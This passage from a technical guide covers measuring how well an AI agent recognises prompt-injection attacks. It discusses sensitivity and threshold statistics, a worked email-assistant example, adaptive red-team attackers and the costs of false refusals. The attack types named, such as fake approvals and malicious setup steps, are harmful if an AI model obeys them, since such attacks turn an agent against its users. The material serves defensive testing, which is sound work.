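Matched pairs are deliberately difficult, so their false-alarm rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. A developer who wants to calculate the harm from false alarms also needs a random sample of the legitimate cases that the agent meets.

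### Families kept out of training

A test of recognition should use whole families of cases that were kept out of the training data. A family is a group of cases built on the same idea, such as fake approvals, malicious setup steps or, on the legitimate side, security warnings that quote an attack. Testers often hold out families of attacks but forget to hold out families of legitimate cases, which makes a model that has memorised which harmless texts to accept look better than it is.

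Laubrock fine-tuned a model for another task, using about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it came to rate the human ones as more AI-like than the AI ones, which a test on news alone would have missed.

### Recording what the model did

The grader needs the user's request, the model's reply and the log of the model's actions. Refusing and ignoring both count as resisting, as before, and asking the user about an attack counts as a hit. If the model tries to obey an attack but gets the command wrong, the grader should record that separately, because the model didn't resist and the attack didn't succeed.

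Asking about a legitimate request is less harmful than refusing it, but it still does some harm. The simplest way to account for questions is to calculate d′ twice, counting them first as resisting and then as acting. If d′ rises only when questions count as resisting, the model has learned when to ask rather than how to decide correctly by itself.

Each case needs more than one run. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict as the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that if the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs per case, adding new cases therefore helps more than adding runs. Miller also advises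 against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

### Several prompts, one comparison

The developer then runs both versions under the same four or five system messages, from permissive to strict. The old version's results are the prompt-only baseline described earlier. Laubrock likewise compared models on the same plain prompt, and treated comparisons between a plain prompt and a chat format as confounded.

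To compare the versions, the developer finds the old version's hit rate at the new version's false-alarm rate. If no prompt gave exactly that false-alarm rate, the developer can reasonably estimate the hit rate from a straight line between the two nearest points on z axes. If the new version's false-alarm rate is outside the range of the old version's points, the developer should write stricter or looser prompts instead of extending the line.

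### Attackers who adapt

For a fair comparison, the same people or the same automated attacker should produce fresh attacks against each version, with the same number of attempts on each. Ideally, the attackers don't know which version they are attacking. Guo and colleagues came close to this when they paid people to attack their models before and after training.

Attackers should also look for false alarms by rewriting legitimate requests until the model rejects them. Guo and colleagues did this during training. Repeating it afterwards with a different attacker would test whether the improvement extends to kinds of wording the model didn't train on.

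A successful attack helps compare two versions of a model only if it works better on one than on the other. Kaur (2026) illustrates the general point with a calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a testing method finds harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. A single test that finds no harm is stronger evidence of safety than five such results from a method whose rates are 90% and 85%. An attack that defeats both versions may show that neither is secure, but it can't show which recognises attacks better.

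### The standard error of d′

The hit and false-alarm rates come from limited samples, so d′ has a margin of error. The usual approximation, which Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967, is

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + FA(1 − FA) / [n₂ φ(z(FA))²]

where n₁ is the number of attacks, n₂ is the number of legitimate cases and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of d′.

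The approximation can fail on small tests. In *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, Suero, Privado and Botella (2017) simulated experiments with 20 to 80 cases of each kind and found that the approximation sometimes greatly overestimated the variance. They recommend an exact calculation from Jeff Miller's *The sampling distribution of d'* (1996) that adds up the results for every possible number of hits and false alarms. Miller found the usual intervals quite accurate for values of d′ up to 2.5 with more than 50–100 cases of each kind. When d′ is close to 5, it can take 1,000 cases before the choice of correction for rates of 0% and 100% stops affecting the result.

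### Bootstrap intervals over items

The formula treats every case as independent and doesn't account for both versions having faced the same cases. A bootstrap handles both problems. The developer draws a new test set at random from the original, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw must keep an attack together with its twin and with both versions' results. The developer recalculates the change in d′ and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

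If the items come in families, the developer should draw whole families. Evan Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for how much the variance grows:

design effect = 1 + (average family size − 1) × correlation within families

With this correction, a widely used knowledge test could not separate five or six of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models, even with 12,032 questions. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, draws whole clusters in this way. It also adjusts for testing many differences at once. Without that adjustment, a developer who checks ten independent families separately has a 40% chance of seeing at least one significant change when nothing has really changed.

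### When there are no false alarms

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Statisticians call the resulting 3/n limit, used earlier for attacks in a company's mail, the rule of three. If there are no false alarms in 3,000 cases, the rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single false alarm would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

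The same rule applies to attacks. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, one defence allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.25% for the rate of unsafe actions, and the study's slightly more cautious method gives 1.58%.

Running the same 100 emails 30 times each doesn't give you 3,000 independent cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) criticises developers' safety claims on similar grounds. One near-perfect result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and a 0% published without the number of trials may be a rounded figure.

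### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests an email assistant on 1,000 matched pairs of attacks and legitimate requests. Before training, it resists 800 attacks and wrongly resists 30 legitimate requests, which count as false alarms. After training, it resists 900 attacks, so the attack success rate falls from 20% to 10%. False alarms rise to 75 in version A of this example and stay at 30 in version B.

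The developer also ran the untrained model under three other prompts. It resisted 66.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, 85.5% at 5% and 93.2% at 11%. When both rates are plotted as z-scores, these points and the original one lie close to a line with a slope of 1, so the simple formula for d′ is appropriate here.

We assume that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and that the legitimate cases in the test are typical of real ones. We express the harm from errors as the equivalent number of false alarms per million instructions.

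| | Before training | After, version A | After, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 3% | 7.5% | 3% |
| d′ (95% interval) | 2.72 (2.54 to 2.90) | 2.72 (2.56 to 2.88) | 3.16 (2.97 to 3.35) |
| c | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Untrained model's hit rate at the same false-alarm rate | 80% | 89.8% | 80% |
| Cost if 1 instruction in 10,000 is an attack | 50,000 | 85,000 | 40,000 |
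| Cost if 1 instruction in 1,000 is an attack | 230,000 | 175,000 | 130,000 |

In version A, the new point lies on the old curve. A stricter prompt would have given the untrained model almost the same hit rate, 89.8%, at the same false-alarm rate. In version B, the trained model resists ten percentage points more attacks than the untrained one at the same false-alarm rate, so it has become better at recognising them.

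The intervals for the *change* in d′ depend on how much the two models' errors overlap. Suppose the model resisted 780 attacks both before and after training, 120 only after and 20 only before. Suppose also that the two models share 20 false alarms in version A and 15 in version B. The change in d′ is 0.00 in version A, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.18, and 0.44 in version B, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.63. The criterion c falls by 0.44 in version A and 0.22 in version B, each with a margin of about 0.09.

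These intervals assume the pairs are independent. If the pairs came from 50 families of 20, with a correlation of 0.05 within families, the interval for version B would widen to 0.18–0.70. If clustering tripled the standard error, the interval would run from −0.12 to 1.00, and the developer could no longer be confident that recognition had improved.

Version A's result doesn't prove that recognition stayed the same, since a gain of 0.18 is consistent with the data. To conclude that only the threshold moved, the developer needs to decide beforehand the largest change that would count as negligible, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit in both directions. Dong and colleagues ran this kind of equivalence test on four models they had trained to act more readily. The test ruled out a change of more than 0.12 in either direction in their measure of sensitivity for two of the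 models and was inconclusive for the other two.

Adding legitimate cases would improve precision more than adding attacks would, because about three-quarters of the variance of d′ before training comes from the false-alarm rate, which is based on only 30 errors. The developer would need roughly 1,800 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 in d′.

### Recognition and cost can point in different directions

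Version A can still be an improvement if the old threshold was too high. It lowers the cost when more than about one instruction in 2,200 is an attack. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it cuts the cost from 230,000 to 175,000, which is within 1% of the lowest cost possible on the old curve. If one in 10,000 is an attack, it raises the cost by 70%.

Dong and colleagues saw both outcomes when they made models more willing to act. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. Balanced accuracy rose wherever a model had been too reluctant, and usually fell or barely changed where a model had already been too willing. In one case it fell by about ten points, because the model already acted in almost every case where it should.

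The cost can rise despite a gain in sensitivity if the threshold moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the developer in version B adds a strict system message that raises hits to 95.8% and false alarms to 7.5%. The d′ is still 3.16, well above its value before training. But if one instruction in 10,000 is an attack, the cost is now about 79,000, compared with 50,000 before training. At that base rate, it is better to use the gain in sensitivity to reduce false alarms. With a higher threshold, the version B model would resist 80% of attacks, the same as before training, but false alarms would fall from 3% to 1% and the cost would fall to about 30,000.

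A developer can often set the threshold with little data. When Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting and tested them on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they used fifty labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the push, it fell in only one. Because attacks are rare on the web, though, the developer would have to write most of the attack examples and allow for the true base rate when setting the threshold.

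Some risks remain too high at any threshold. For these, the developer can require confirmation or a fixed check before the model acts. In *NetInjectBench*, the defence that allowed no unsafe actions was a policy gate, which checks proposed actions against rules. A safety prompt alone allowed unsafe actions in 25.6% of the attack scenarios. But a fixed list of permitted commands also blocked approved network changes, so the developer should test any check on legitimate cases too.

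| Result of the test | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The new version is on the old curve | Set the threshold that costs least, by prompt if possible. More training of the same kind is unlikely to help |
| The new version is above the old curve only for families used in training | Train more, with a wider variety of attacks and legitimate cases that resemble them |
| The new version is above the old curve for unfamiliar families, but the cost has risen | Keep the new version and move its threshold |
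| The cost is still too high at the best threshold, mostly because of a few risky actions | Require confirmation or a policy check for those actions |
| The interval includes both no change and a worthwhile gain | Add independent test cases, especially legitimate ones, before deciding |
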